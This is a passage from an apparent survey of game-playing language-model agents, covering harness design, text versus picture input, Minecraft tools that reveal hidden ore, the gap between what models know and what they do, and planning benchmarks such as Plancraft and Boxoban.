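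The second view seems closer to the truth when the agent itself writes the simulator, at least as a description of the whole system. Some other harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 give the model much more direction than PRO-LONG, whose prompt is about 30 lines long. One that Fox and colleagues tested has a prompt of about 600 lines, with instructions to build and maintain a simulator, so some of the credit for the method belongs to the people who wrote the prompt. ARC Prize's human testers could not run code, so ARC Prize treats Astra's games in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

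A top score doesn't require a coded simulator, however. ARC Prize doesn't let models run code unless it says so, and it reported no such tool for Astra's score of 99.9 per cent. Astra kept notes on the games in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the next few moves in order. NVIDIA also built its ARC-AGI-3 agent around direct play instead of an explicit program of the game's rules.

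Simulators also suit ARC-AGI-3 unusually well because its games have no randomness and their rules and goals are fixed. In NetHack, code can find the shortest path to a staircase already on the map, as PRO-LONG's prompt suggests. But code can't search the whole game this way, because the dungeon is mostly hidden, fights depend on chance, and 93 possible actions allow about 5 × 10¹⁹ sequences of ten moves.

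## Experiments that change what an agent can see

Most of a NetHack dungeon or a Minecraft world is out of sight, and an agent can't plan a route to a staircase or an ore it doesn't know about. What it knows depends partly on where it has looked and how the harness presents the game. Researchers have varied the presentation by swapping text for pictures, and a study from November 2026 varied which facts about the world the agent could access.

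### BALROG with pictures

In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues had seven models play with a picture of the current state added to the text description, while earlier observations in the prompt stayed in text. GPT-4o's average fell from 32.34 to 22.56, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.64 to 35.48.

Those averages don't cover the same games. TextWorld has no pictures, so the text average includes six games and the picture average only five. These are the scores on the five games they share:

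| Game | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, with picture | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabyAI | 77.60 | 62.00 | 68.00 | 82.00 |
| Crafter | 33.10 | 26.81 | 32.73 | 37.27 |
| Baba Is AI | 33.66 | 18.62 | 37.50 | 34.45 |
| MiniHack | 10.00 | 5.00 | 15.00 | 22.50 |
| NetHack | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| Average of the five | 30.95 | 22.56 | 30.76 | 35.48 |

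With TextWorld left out of both averages, adding pictures lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.4 points and raised Claude's by 4.7. GPT-4o's loss is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Claude's gain is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could be chance. Nearly all of Gemini 1.5 Pro's apparent gain of almost five points comes from leaving its TextWorld score of zero out of the average with pictures.

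In text mode, the prompts for NetHack and MiniHack include a map drawn in keyboard characters. The picture replaces that map, so these games aren't a clean test of adding a picture. In BabyAI, Crafter and Baba Is AI, the picture is added to the text, and GPT-4o still did worse with it in all three.

### Why more information can lower a score

If GPT-4o had ignored the picture, it would have scored about the same as before, so the picture must have made its choices worse. For example, the text might place a key one step right and two steps down, while the model interprets the picture as showing it two steps right. The model then has two positions for the key and may act on the wrong one.

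*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports a similar drop on grid puzzles. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10 per cent of them from text alone, but only 2.8 per cent when it also got pictures. The paper attributes the drop to the model's trouble connecting text and pictures, especially matching the picture to positions on the grid.

Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Many models learn from natural images paired with text, which teaches them to describe a scene rather than act in it. The tiles of a grid game also look nothing like a photograph. They think Claude did better partly because Anthropic had trained it to operate a computer. This is plausible, but Claude and GPT-4o differ in many other ways.

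One experiment redrew Crafter with Minecraft's 3D models and textures to test whether unfamiliar graphics were keeping scores low. Crafter's flat tiles may be unfamiliar, but the web is full of Minecraft pictures, so scores should have risen if the graphics were the main obstacle.

| Model | Flat tiles (%) | 3D textures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.27 ± 3.14 | 25.45 ± 4.18 |
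| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.50 ± 2.07 | 30.45 ± 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 26.81 ± 3.74 | 24.55 ± 3.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.70 ± 4.43 | 19.09 ± 2.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.91 ± 3.13 | 17.27 ± 2.38 |

All five models did worse, though only Claude's drop is clearly larger than the noise. The paper also tested two Llama models, but it reports two different flat-tile scores for each, so they have no reliable baseline.

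The result counts against the idea that familiar-looking graphics would fix the problem. The problem could still come from a lack of practice at acting on pictures of any kind. A 3D view may also make it harder to count the cells between the player and a tree, which could have offset any benefit from the familiar textures.

### Pictures since 2025

Newer models still tend to do worse with images than with text. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of commercial video games, found that performance dropped substantially when models got only screenshots. Adding screenshots to text had mixed effects. Claude, for example, gained 16.6 points in *Street Fighter III*, where the position of a fighter's limbs is hard to describe in words.

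In *VisGym* (2026), GPT-5 played four puzzles both as pictures and as drawings made of keyboard characters. It succeeded three to four times as often with the characters in most of the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in one puzzle, got worse in another and barely changed in two. The open-weight models did poorly with both.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B were tested on mazes with locked doors and gates. In total, they solved 27 of 45 games when given a picture and a text description of the current state, but only 5 when given the picture alone. No other change to the prompt or the history had nearly as large an effect.

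However, *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests agents in multiplayer games, found that reasoning models did only slightly better with text and stayed far below the benchmark's oracle scores. Evidently, they struggled partly because they made poor decisions.

The picture contains enough information to play Crafter well, so missing information doesn't explain why a general model fails when it plays from pictures. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained a tiny model of 12.6 million parameters to play from the screen, a list of its completed achievements and its own notes. After 50 million decisions, the model averaged 18.48 of the 22 achievements. Playing from text, GPT-6 Astra averaged 16.90 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 15.00. The conditions differ too much to rank the three, since the tiny model had trained extensively on this one game.

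Astra's Crafter score of 16.90 is equivalent to 77 per cent on BALROG's scale, compared with about 33 per cent for the best models of 2024. Much of what seemed to limit language agents in Crafter no longer does, at least when the model reads the game as text.

### What language wrappers leave out

So far, text has been the condition in which the agent knows what is on the screen. This requires a language wrapper that describes the screen properly, and several wrappers don't.

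BALROG's text description of Crafter leaves out information that the picture shows, which may be why adding the picture helped Claude. The opening observation lists only three things, although 63 cells are in view, and "3 steps to your north-west" could mean different numbers of steps north and west.

The wrapper for Baba Is AI leaves out where the edges of the grid are. A player who can see the grid knows at once when a word block is against the edge and can't go any further, but an agent using text has to find this out by trying. GPT-4o's score in this game still nearly halved when it was given the picture, so a picture can supply a missing fact and do more harm than good overall.

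Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, measured how much the wrapper matters. They used Craftax, an expanded version of Crafter with nine floors, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol play it in three formats, with five games in each:

| Format | Share of maximum reward (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Craftax's own text description | 0.3 |
| Picture | 3.7 |
| Grid of symbols with a legend | 11.4 |

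The grid is also text, but it puts each symbol where the object is, so the model doesn't have to rebuild a map from a list of coordinates. Two smaller OpenAI models also did best with it. The model played better from the picture than from Craftax's own description but worse than from the grid, so whether pictures appear to be better than text depends on which text format they are compared with.

*VISTA* (2026) is another reason not to treat text as the safe choice. Most harnesses for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games turn the board into a grid of numbers, while VISTA's harness uses images by default and outscores the official implementation. It also changes how the model keeps its conversation history, so the higher score can't be attributed to images alone.

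### Ore behind solid rock

A wrapper can also give an agent information a player couldn't see. Orak excludes some of its games from the screenshot-only test because their text included items outside the current frame. In Minecraft, the extra information can determine how far an agent gets.

Minecraft agents built on language models often act through tools. The model calls a tool such as "mineBlock" with diamond ore as the target, and the tool's code finds the ore, walks there and digs it out. The code searches the part of the world that the game has loaded around the player, including blocks buried in rock, so the agent can go straight to diamond ore it has never seen.

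Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, built a version of Minecraft in which they can switch this knowledge on and off. They compared two regimes:

- In the perception-grounded regime (G), the agent and its tools know only what is in line of sight within 64 blocks or what the agent has touched or changed. They forget a block 20 seconds after last observing it.
- In the loaded-state regime (L), they know every block and creature in the loaded area, which reaches at least 64 blocks in each horizontal direction and covers the full height of the world.

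In the grounded regime, the agent sees in all directions at once, even in the dark, and gets the correct name of every block it sees. Misreading a picture therefore can't explain much of a failure here.

Yi and colleagues checked the switch with pairs of worlds that differed only in where the ore was hidden. A scripted player took the same actions in both worlds under G and mined the ore in both under L.

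Six models then played two tasks with the same prompts and tools. Survival lasts an hour of game time and awards points for the furthest of 22 milestones the agent reaches, for example 130 for an iron pickaxe, 150 for a diamond and 210 for entering the Nether, a dangerous second region. Discovery lasts two hours and counts the kinds of item the agent obtains.

Each model played each task five times per regime in each of ten worlds. Some worlds are easier than others, so Yi and colleagues compared the regimes within each world before averaging:

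effect = average over the 10 worlds of (mean of 5 runs under L − mean of 5 runs under G)

The brackets contain 95 per cent intervals, which they obtained by repeatedly resampling the ten worlds:

| Model | Survival, G | Survival, L | Survival effect | Discovery effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | +43.6 [36.4, 50.8] | +35.1 [29.9, 40.5] |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | +37.2 [30.8, 44.2] | +13.9 [5.7, 23.3] |
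| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | +40.0 [33.0, 46.6] | +19.8 [14.4, 25.8] |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | +32.2 [25.4, 40.0] | +14.5 [8.4, 20.8] |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | +35.8 [24.6, 49.6] | +20.0 [16.1, 24.2] |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | +10.0 [−0.4, 23.2] | −0.6 [−4.5, 4.2] |

For the five stronger models, the Survival effect was positive in every world and larger than the gap between good and middling models. Kimi led the three Flash models by 15 to 18 points under G, but under L each Flash model scored at least 14 points above Kimi's score under G. Minecraft scores from harnesses with different rules about hidden blocks are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

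The smallest model gained little from knowing where the diamonds were because it rarely got far enough to make the pickaxe needed to mine them.

### How crafting turns into searching

Yi and colleagues also split the Survival task into eleven stages and ran each one separately. In the diamond pickaxe stage, the agent starts in a cave with an iron pickaxe, a crafting table, wood, food and torches, and has 15 minutes of game time. Crafting a diamond pickaxe requires three diamonds and two sticks.

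Under L, the task is a crafting problem because a tool finds diamond ore when the agent asks for it. The agent then mines the ore and crafts the pickaxe. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash succeeded in all 30 attempts, one of which took about 35 blocks of travel and just over a minute.

Under G, the same call finds nothing, because no diamond is in view. The agent has to choose a depth, dig tunnels to expose new rock, and decide when to give up on an area. DeepSeek succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts, and 18 of the 19 failed attempts ran out of time. One agent travelled about 466 blocks without getting a diamond.

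Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, because the agent's instructions state where diamonds form and recommend digging branching tunnels. The task was also possible, since 22 of 30 volunteers made the pickaxe under G with the same tools and one attempt each. However, the volunteers saw the known blocks as a 3D scene, while the model received them as data. This difference may account for part of the volunteers' lead, given how much the format mattered in Craftax.

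The other stages fit the same pattern. In stages with nothing hidden to find, such as making stone tools, DeepSeek completed 148 of 150 attempts under G and 149 of 150 under L. In the five stages that required finding a hidden target, it completed 41 attempts under G and 125 under L. In the stage where it had to kill blazes, flying monsters that throw fireballs, it mostly died under both regimes. These stage tests used a single world and two of the six models, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

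Full games show the same pattern. The Flash models got a diamond in 32 to 40 per cent of Survival runs under G and 76 to 94 per cent under L. Doubling DeepSeek's time under G raised its score by only 7.4 points, leaving it 29.8 points below its score under L. In Discovery, the extra items under L came mostly from underground or from creatures, while results for items made from surface materials hardly changed.

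### Where the hidden facts get in

The two regimes also differ in range and in how long the agent remembers a block, so Yi and colleagues removed only the line-of-sight rule from G. This closed 93 per cent of the Survival gap for DeepSeek and 96 per cent for GLM. Letting DeepSeek remember every block it had seen made almost no difference.

In the next experiment, the model's own observations and queries stayed grounded, and only the tools could read hidden blocks. DeepSeek recovered 70 per cent of the gap (interval 48 to 92) and GLM 98 per cent (81 to 121). In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls to a tunnelling tool, the tool returned a target's position before digging any blocks.

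Checking an agent's prompt is therefore not enough to find out what it knows. Yi and colleagues read the published code of Voyager, a well-known Minecraft agent from 2023, and of three later agents, and found tools that search loaded blocks without testing whether the player can see them. They didn't run those agents, so the size of the effect on published scores is unknown. Agents that play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse don't have this shortcut.

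Other games can have similar leaks. *Where It Breaks* (2026) describes a Pac-Man project in which, at one stage, the harness used the game's internal state to generate and check strategies, and the model only looked at the screen and picked one. CodeHack's NetHack skills, by contrast, find routes on a map of what the hero has already seen.

### Misreading, missing facts and failing to look

An agent may fail to mine a diamond because it mistakes the ore for stone, because it never digs where the ore is, or because the harness never reports ore that is in plain view. All three failures produce the same score, but they support different conclusions about the test.

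An agent that misreads the screen may still plan well for the situation it perceives, so misreading makes the score a worse measure of planning. Those failures should count if the claim is that the agent can play from a screen as people do, because reading the screen is then part of the task. A fair report would give two scores, one from images and one from an accurate text version of the same facts.

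A test is flawed, whatever it claims to measure, if its harness leaves out something a human player would see, such as the edge of the Baba Is AI grid. Revealing ore inside rock, as the loaded-state tools do, is also a flaw, because Minecraft hides that ore from every player. This second flaw raises scores instead of lowering them.

At least in games about exploring, an agent that fails to look is failing at part of what the game tests. Deciding where to dig with limited food and time is planning under uncertainty. An agent that can't do this hasn't mastered the long chain of steps from wood to diamond, even if it knows the recipes well.

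Misreading can be hard to distinguish from a failure to investigate. In their main test, Guruprasad and colleagues used mazes in which some gates open only when the agent operates a switch, but they didn't tell the models what a switch does. The agent succeeded in none of the 105 games with a switch, although it stood on a working switch in 38 of them. They conclude that the models never discovered what switches do.

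But those games used pictures alone, which had cut successes from 27 to 5 in the earlier test. A model that doesn't detect the switch it is standing on is unlikely to try it. Explaining how every object works didn't increase successes in that earlier test (25 with the explanation, 27 without), so lack of information about the rules may not have been the main obstacle. Running the 105 games again with a text description of each state would show how many of the failures came from misreading the picture.

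## Separate tests of game knowledge and of planning

An agent that walks past a switch may not know what switches do, or it may know and still not use one. Researchers often can't tell which from the record of the game, so they also test knowledge and planning separately. To test knowledge, they ask a model questions about the game, give it the rules to read, or change the rules so that what it has learned misleads it. To test planning, they use puzzles short enough that an ordinary program can find the best solution.

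### Five questions about NetHack

Paglieri and colleagues asked seven of BALROG's 2024 models five questions about NetHack, outside any game. Three were about what happens when a player eats rotten food, eats too much, or climbs the stairs on level one. The other two were about whether it is a good idea to turn a monster invisible or to pray to an angry god. Both are bad ideas, because an invisible monster is harder to fight and an angry god punishes the player.

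They graded the facts in each answer, and also whether the model concluded that players should avoid the behaviour. Then they checked whether the same model avoided it in its own games. The table counts partial credit as a right answer:

| Behaviour | Models that advised against it | Models that faced the situation | Models that made the mistake | Made it despite advising against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
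| Eating rotten food | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Overeating | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Climbing the stairs on level one | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Turning a monster invisible | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Praying to an angry god | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Rotten food is the clearest case of a knowing-doing gap. All seven models advised against eating it, and five ate it anyway.

The stairs are a much weaker example, although Paglieri and colleagues give them first. They write that models leave the dungeon while knowing that this ends the game, but of the six models that left, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had concluded that players should avoid leaving. Ignorance is enough to explain why the other four left.

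Across all five questions, models made the mistake in 9 of the 17 cases where they had given the right advice, and in 6 of the 7 where they had not given it. Knowledge seems to have helped, though 24 cases are too few to estimate how much.

The quiz is also easier than it looks because every question is about something a player should avoid, so a model that always advises caution would get all the conclusions right. In half of the 14 answers that got the facts wrong, the model still reached the right conclusion. The wording of the food question also gives away the danger, whereas in play the game offers the hero a corpse without calling it rotten.

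### Why models act against what they know

An agent has to look only one action ahead to avoid eating a rotten corpse or climbing out of the dungeon. These mistakes are therefore poor evidence about long-term planning, even though they keep NetHack scores low.

*Agentic Large Language Models* considers three explanations for a similar gap in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. The model may lack the ability and only appear to have it when questioned. It may have the ability but not use it unless the prompt calls for it. Or it may represent the relevant facts internally without those facts influencing its actions. The second explanation has some support, because models do better when a prompt first makes them consider what the other person believes.

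In NetHack, the second explanation would mean that the model knows about rotten food but doesn't recall it when offered a jackal corpse to eat. A harness could test this by asking the model before every meal how old the food is and whether it is safe. If the deaths stopped, the model had the knowledge but had failed to retrieve it. Paglieri and colleagues asked their questions only outside the game, so their results can't distinguish between the explanations.

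A model's knowledge may also be too general to determine a move. *VideoGameBench* (2025), a test on popular video games, gives an example in which Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it should walk down through a door, then kept pressing "down" without lining its character up with the door. The paper argues that poor vision can't be the whole problem, because the agent had the earlier frames and could see that nothing was changing. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes agents that correctly said that mobility matters but didn't consistently connect this with the number of legal moves a position would leave them.

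The gap also appears in bandit tasks, which have no map or story. The agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. A standard method gives each option a value based on its past rewards, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and picks the option with the highest value. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 2 27B worked out these values correctly in 89 per cent of its written explanations. *PaperGuide* (2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a version with three options. The model reasoned correctly in 13.7 per cent of steps. Even when it did, it chose the best option 41.6 per cent of the time, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

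Reasoning at length before acting does not always close the gap between what a model reports and what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on a nine-by-nine grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Every prompt showed the whole grid, so the model had nothing to explore or remember. In three examples, it correctly reported in a separate query that a wall blocked one direction, and then chose that direction anyway.

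To measure the gap over 3,194 decisions, they estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and its preferences from its choices. The gap for one decision is:

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

Both values use the model's estimated beliefs and preferences, so an agent that acts consistently on its beliefs has a gap of zero, even if those beliefs are wrong. Reasoning reduced the average measured gap by about 43 per cent, from 0.467 when the model had to act at once to 0.268.

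The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated preferences predicted the model's actions poorly. In situations not used to fit them, they predicted 29.2 per cent of actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after. Guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. Some of the apparent gap may be error in the estimates, and some of the improvement may come from a better fit. The three collisions with walls are simpler evidence that a reasoning model can act against what it reports, but three cases are too few to tell how common this is.

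### Giving GPT-4 the Crafter paper

Researchers can also give an agent the game knowledge and measure how much its play improves. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 read the source text of Hafner's Crafter paper. GPT-4 discarded paragraphs that wouldn't help a player and condensed the rest into notes on objects, goals, actions and their requirements. The harness added these notes to the prompts during play.

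Before each action, GPT-4 answered the same nine questions. They covered what was nearby, whether the last action had worked, which tasks mattered most and whether the requirements for each promising action were met. The last asked for the best action. The prompt for each question included only the earlier answers it depended on.

This agent earned an average reward of 12.3, compared with 14.3 for human experts. The reward is roughly the number of achievements reached. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system, earned 11.7 after training for a million steps. The human experts had a much larger lead on Hafner's score, which rewards reaching rare achievements. They scored 50.5, compared with 27.3 for the agent.

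Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the agent. Each figure is an average over five games, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| What GPT-4 had | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Full notes and nine linked questions | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| The same, minus one crafting rule | 9.4 ± 1.8 |
| Only the actions and their requirements, nine linked questions | 8.2 ± 0.2 |
| No notes, nine linked questions | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
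| Full notes, an instruction to think step by step | 7.3 ± 4.4 |
| Full notes, nine questions in a plain list | 4.3 ± 3.9 |
| Full notes, only the last question | 2.4 ± 1.3 |

The rise from 0.5 to 12.3 overstates the value of knowing the game. Random play earns 2.1, so GPT-4 without notes did worse than chance. The notes listed the actions, so without them the agent may not have known which commands existed. With only the actions and their requirements, the agent earned 8.2, and the rest of the paper added 4.1.

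The last row is relevant to the knowing-doing gap. GPT-4 earned 2.4, about the same as random play, when it had the full notes in its prompt but only one question to answer. The agent that earned 12.3 had the same facts but answered eight more questions before each move. Those questions made it check the facts against the situation, which fits the idea that models often have knowledge they don't retrieve. They also gave it far more text in which to work out a plan, so better retrieval is probably not the only reason for the improvement.

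The deleted rule was that making a wooden pickaxe requires a nearby table. Eleven later achievements depend on that pickaxe. GPT-4 tried to make it without a table, failed, and found the missing requirement by trial and error. It lost time but kept about three quarters of its reward. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that reused the notes, points out that even the full notes omit how much wood a table needs and how much stone a furnace needs, so all these agents had to discover some rules themselves.

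The agent also never placed a stone, one of the easiest achievements. Hafner's paper didn't present placing stones as useful, and GPT-4 stuck to its recommendations.

Good notes don't guarantee good play with another model. With GPT-3.5, the reward fell to 3.3. *AgentKit* (2024) reran the method with GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, and got much worse results than the original. Its developers suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was worse at spatial reasoning and more likely to get stuck.

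### Crafter with different rules

Reading the paper helped GPT-4 partly because the paper was accurate. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces versions of Crafter in which a player's usual knowledge is wrong. The terrain can change, so that coal lies in grassland or lava is safe to walk on. The survival rules can change, so that cows attack and zombies are edible. What the player gets from each material and which tools are needed can also change, so that mining stone produces diamonds and a table requires two diamonds.

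A program checked that the player could still reach every achievement and that the world held enough materials. The 22 achievements stayed the same, so scores in different worlds are roughly comparable.

The table gives average rewards. The first three columns are for agents running on a GPT-4 model from January 2024. The first agent wrote out its reasoning before acting, the second also stored plans that had worked, and the third stored plans and wrote down rules it inferred from experience. DreamerV3 learned each world from scratch over a million steps.

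| World | GPT-4, reasoning | GPT-4, stored plans | GPT-4, inferred rules | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal Crafter | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain changed | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival changed | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Materials and tools changed | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain, materials and tools | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
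| Survival, materials and tools | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All changed | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

Changing the terrain alone had little effect on performance, but changing materials and tools reduced it much more, especially for the agent with stored plans. That agent kept only successful plans, so it had no record of why the others had failed.

An altered world might be harder whatever the player expects. DreamerV3 helps test this because it starts with no expectations about cows or stone. When survival, materials and tools all changed, its reward fell from 11.5 to 9.6, while the basic GPT-4 agent's fell from 7.7 to 1.5. GPT-4's larger drop in this world therefore probably came from false expectations and too little time to correct them. In the world where everything changed, DreamerV3 also lost more than half its reward, so that world is harder for any player.

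Skilled Crafter players are a fairer comparison for the GPT-4 agents than DreamerV3, which had far more practice. The players started with the same false expectations as the agents and earned 16 to 18 in the altered worlds after five games. The two GPT-4 agents with long-term storage also had five learning games.

Tang and colleagues then gave the basic agent the true rules of the world where it had earned 1.5. Its reward rose to 4.9, compared with 7.9 when it had the rules of normal Crafter. Not knowing the rules explains about half of the gap between 1.5 and 7.9. Even with the rules in its prompt, the agent had trouble applying them when they contradicted what it had learned in training.

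Giving the basic agent the rules of ordinary Crafter in its prompt cut its reward from 5.0 to 1.8 in the world with changed materials and tools, where those rules were false. The agent evidently relied on the written rules instead of learning from what happened in the game.

In normal Crafter, by contrast, written rules raised the reward only from 7.7 to 7.9. Notes helped much more in SPRING, probably because the model in Mars already knew much of the game. It answered 81 per cent of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter correctly, whereas the training data of the GPT-4 used in SPRING ended before Crafter came out, according to Wu and colleagues. As with the hint booklets in text adventures, the benefit of information depends on what the model already knows and how well it can use what it is given.

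GPT-6 Astra unlocked 16.90 achievements in ordinary Crafter, more than twice as many as this GPT-4, but part of the difference may come from better knowledge of a game that researchers have written about for five years. Running Astra in the altered worlds would show how much of its advantage remains when that knowledge is wrong.

### Boulders that can't be pulled back

In Boxoban, a collection of *Sokoban*-style puzzles, the player can see everything and needs very little game knowledge. MiniHack's version has four boulders and four fountains. The hero must push a boulder onto each fountain and can't pull boulders back.

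If the hero pushes a boulder into a corner, it is stuck, because the hero would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. A boulder against a straight wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so the puzzle is lost if no free fountain lies along that wall. The hero can go on pushing other boulders for dozens of moves before the mistake becomes obvious, so a good player has to spot it before making the push.

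None of the 12 models that Paglieri and colleagues tested in 2024 solved any Boxoban puzzles. They ran each task only five times per model, so the result is weak evidence about any single model. A model that could solve a quarter of the puzzles would still fail five in a row 24 per cent of the time, but luck is a much less likely explanation for all 12 failing.

The models were supposed to name a move without first writing out any reasoning, so the test shows how well they chose moves without deliberation. They also had to read the boulders' positions from a map of keyboard characters, and a model that misplaces a boulder by one cell can ruin the puzzle with an otherwise sensible push.

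A solver could help separate these failures by replaying each recorded game to find the first push that made the puzzle unsolvable. Comparing the model's stated reason for that push with the real map would show whether the model had misread the position or failed to foresee the result. If many games contained no such push, the agents had more likely wandered until time ran out.

More recently, Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on the grid with the key and door. They used a planning program to find the best moves from every position, and repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning to see which move it would choose at that point. That move was among the best available in 76.7 per cent of the interruptions. This average includes interruptions early in the reasoning, so it understates the quality of the final choices. The model's choice typically stopped changing about halfway through its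 reasoning. Mistakes matter far less in this puzzle than in Boxoban, because a bad step wastes time but never makes the goal unreachable.

### Crafting a green bed

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) turns Minecraft's crafting screen into a planning test with no walking, digging or fighting. The agent starts with a fixed set of items, some of them useless for the task, and must craft a named object in at most 30 steps.

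The agent has two basic actions, moving items between slots and smelting them. To craft something, it places ingredients on a 3×3 grid, often in a particular pattern, and takes the product from an output slot. There are 634 recipes.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent must craft a green bed. It already has a white bed and a cactus, so the task takes four actions: smelt the cactus into green dye, put the dye on the grid, put the bed on the grid and take out the green bed.

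A longer version would start with a cactus, a log and three blocks of white wool. Working backwards from the goal gives:

1. A green bed needs a white bed and green dye.
2. Green dye needs a smelted cactus.
3. A white bed needs three blocks of wool and three wooden planks.
4. Planks need a log.

A straightforward plan then takes 13 actions. The agent smelts the cactus (1), puts the log on the grid and takes out the planks (2), places three planks and three blocks of wool (6), and takes out the white bed (1). Finally, it puts the bed and the dye on the grid (2) and takes out the green bed (1).

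Even in this 13-action task, the longest chain in which each action depends on the one before is only six actions. The agent puts the log in the crafting grid, takes out the planks, places the last plank, takes out the white bed, puts it back in the grid, and takes out the green bed. The order of the other actions is more flexible, since the agent could smelt the cactus at any point before it needs the dye and place the wool before the planks.

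Dagan and colleagues wrote a program that searches the recipes and produces an efficient solution to compare with the agent's. Some agents could also look up an item and get the exact recipe from the Minecraft Wiki, including where each ingredient goes. The table shows success rates on solvable tasks for agents that could write down their thoughts:

| Model | All tasks, no wiki (%) | All tasks, with wiki (%) | Hard tasks, no wiki (%) | Hard tasks, with wiki (%) |
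| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 67 | 2 | 31 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 52 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 20 | 30 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 23 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 22 | 0 | 2 |

Missing recipes were clearly a large part of the problem. With the wiki, Llama 3.3 70B solved 91 per cent of the easy tasks and 83 per cent of the medium ones, but still failed more than two thirds of the hard ones. The hard tasks combine more recipes and more items, so these failures are better evidence of a planning limit than anything in the NetHack games. The step limit may also have contributed, because the model took about four more actions than the reference program when it succeeded, and a long task leaves few spare steps.

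Qwen3, released in 2025, was the only reasoning model tested, and it benefited least from the wiki. It looked up a recipe only 0.79 times per task on average, against 2.51 for Llama 3.3 70B, so it could gain little from it. The harness also deleted Qwen3's reasoning after each step, a setting that badly hurt OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3. Plancraft therefore doesn't show how well a strong reasoning model plans, and all the models tested are far behind those of late 2026.

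The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained more from training on the planner's solutions than from the wiki. After training on 1,145 examples, it solved 40 per cent of the tasks without looking anything up. But it solved only 11 per cent of the hard tasks, so most of its improvement was on shorter ones.

About one task in six is impossible because the designers removed a key material. In some runs, the agent could end a task by declaring it impossible. Dagan and colleagues graded these declarations with the F1 score, which is high only if an agent identifies most of the impossible tasks and rarely gives up on solvable ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45 without the wiki and 0.71 with it.

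Even with the wiki, Qwen3 scored only 0.38 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.32, compared with 0.29 for an agent that declared every task impossible. When allowed to give up, both models also abandoned tasks they could have solved. Qwen3's success rate fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 22 to 12 per cent.

### From 30 steps to thousands

If a model knows the rules and solves short puzzles but still fails in a long game, the cause must be something the short tests left out, such as exploring, remembering, choosing goals or staying accurate for thousands of steps. Failing a short test also reveals a weakness, but not necessarily the one that limits the model in the full game. GPT-4o solved no Boxoban puzzles, yet many of its NetHack games ended when it ate rotten food, a mistake unrelated to planning a sequence of pushes.

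Short puzzles also can't detect small error rates that matter a great deal in a long game. Suppose an agent avoids a fatal mistake with probability p at each step, and that mistakes are independent. Its chance of surviving n steps is pⁿ:

| Chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each step | Survives 30 steps | Survives 5,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 97.0% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 60.7% |

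The two agents perform almost equally over 30 steps. The better one would solve only two or three more of the 97 solvable tasks in Plancraft's smaller test set. But over 5,000 steps, the limit that Cupiał and colleagues set for NetHack, the better agent would usually survive and the other would nearly always die.

Real games are more complicated than this calculation. An agent can recover from most mistakes, but one bad decision can also lead to others. A hero who misses a meal may have to fight while weak and then waste a prayer.

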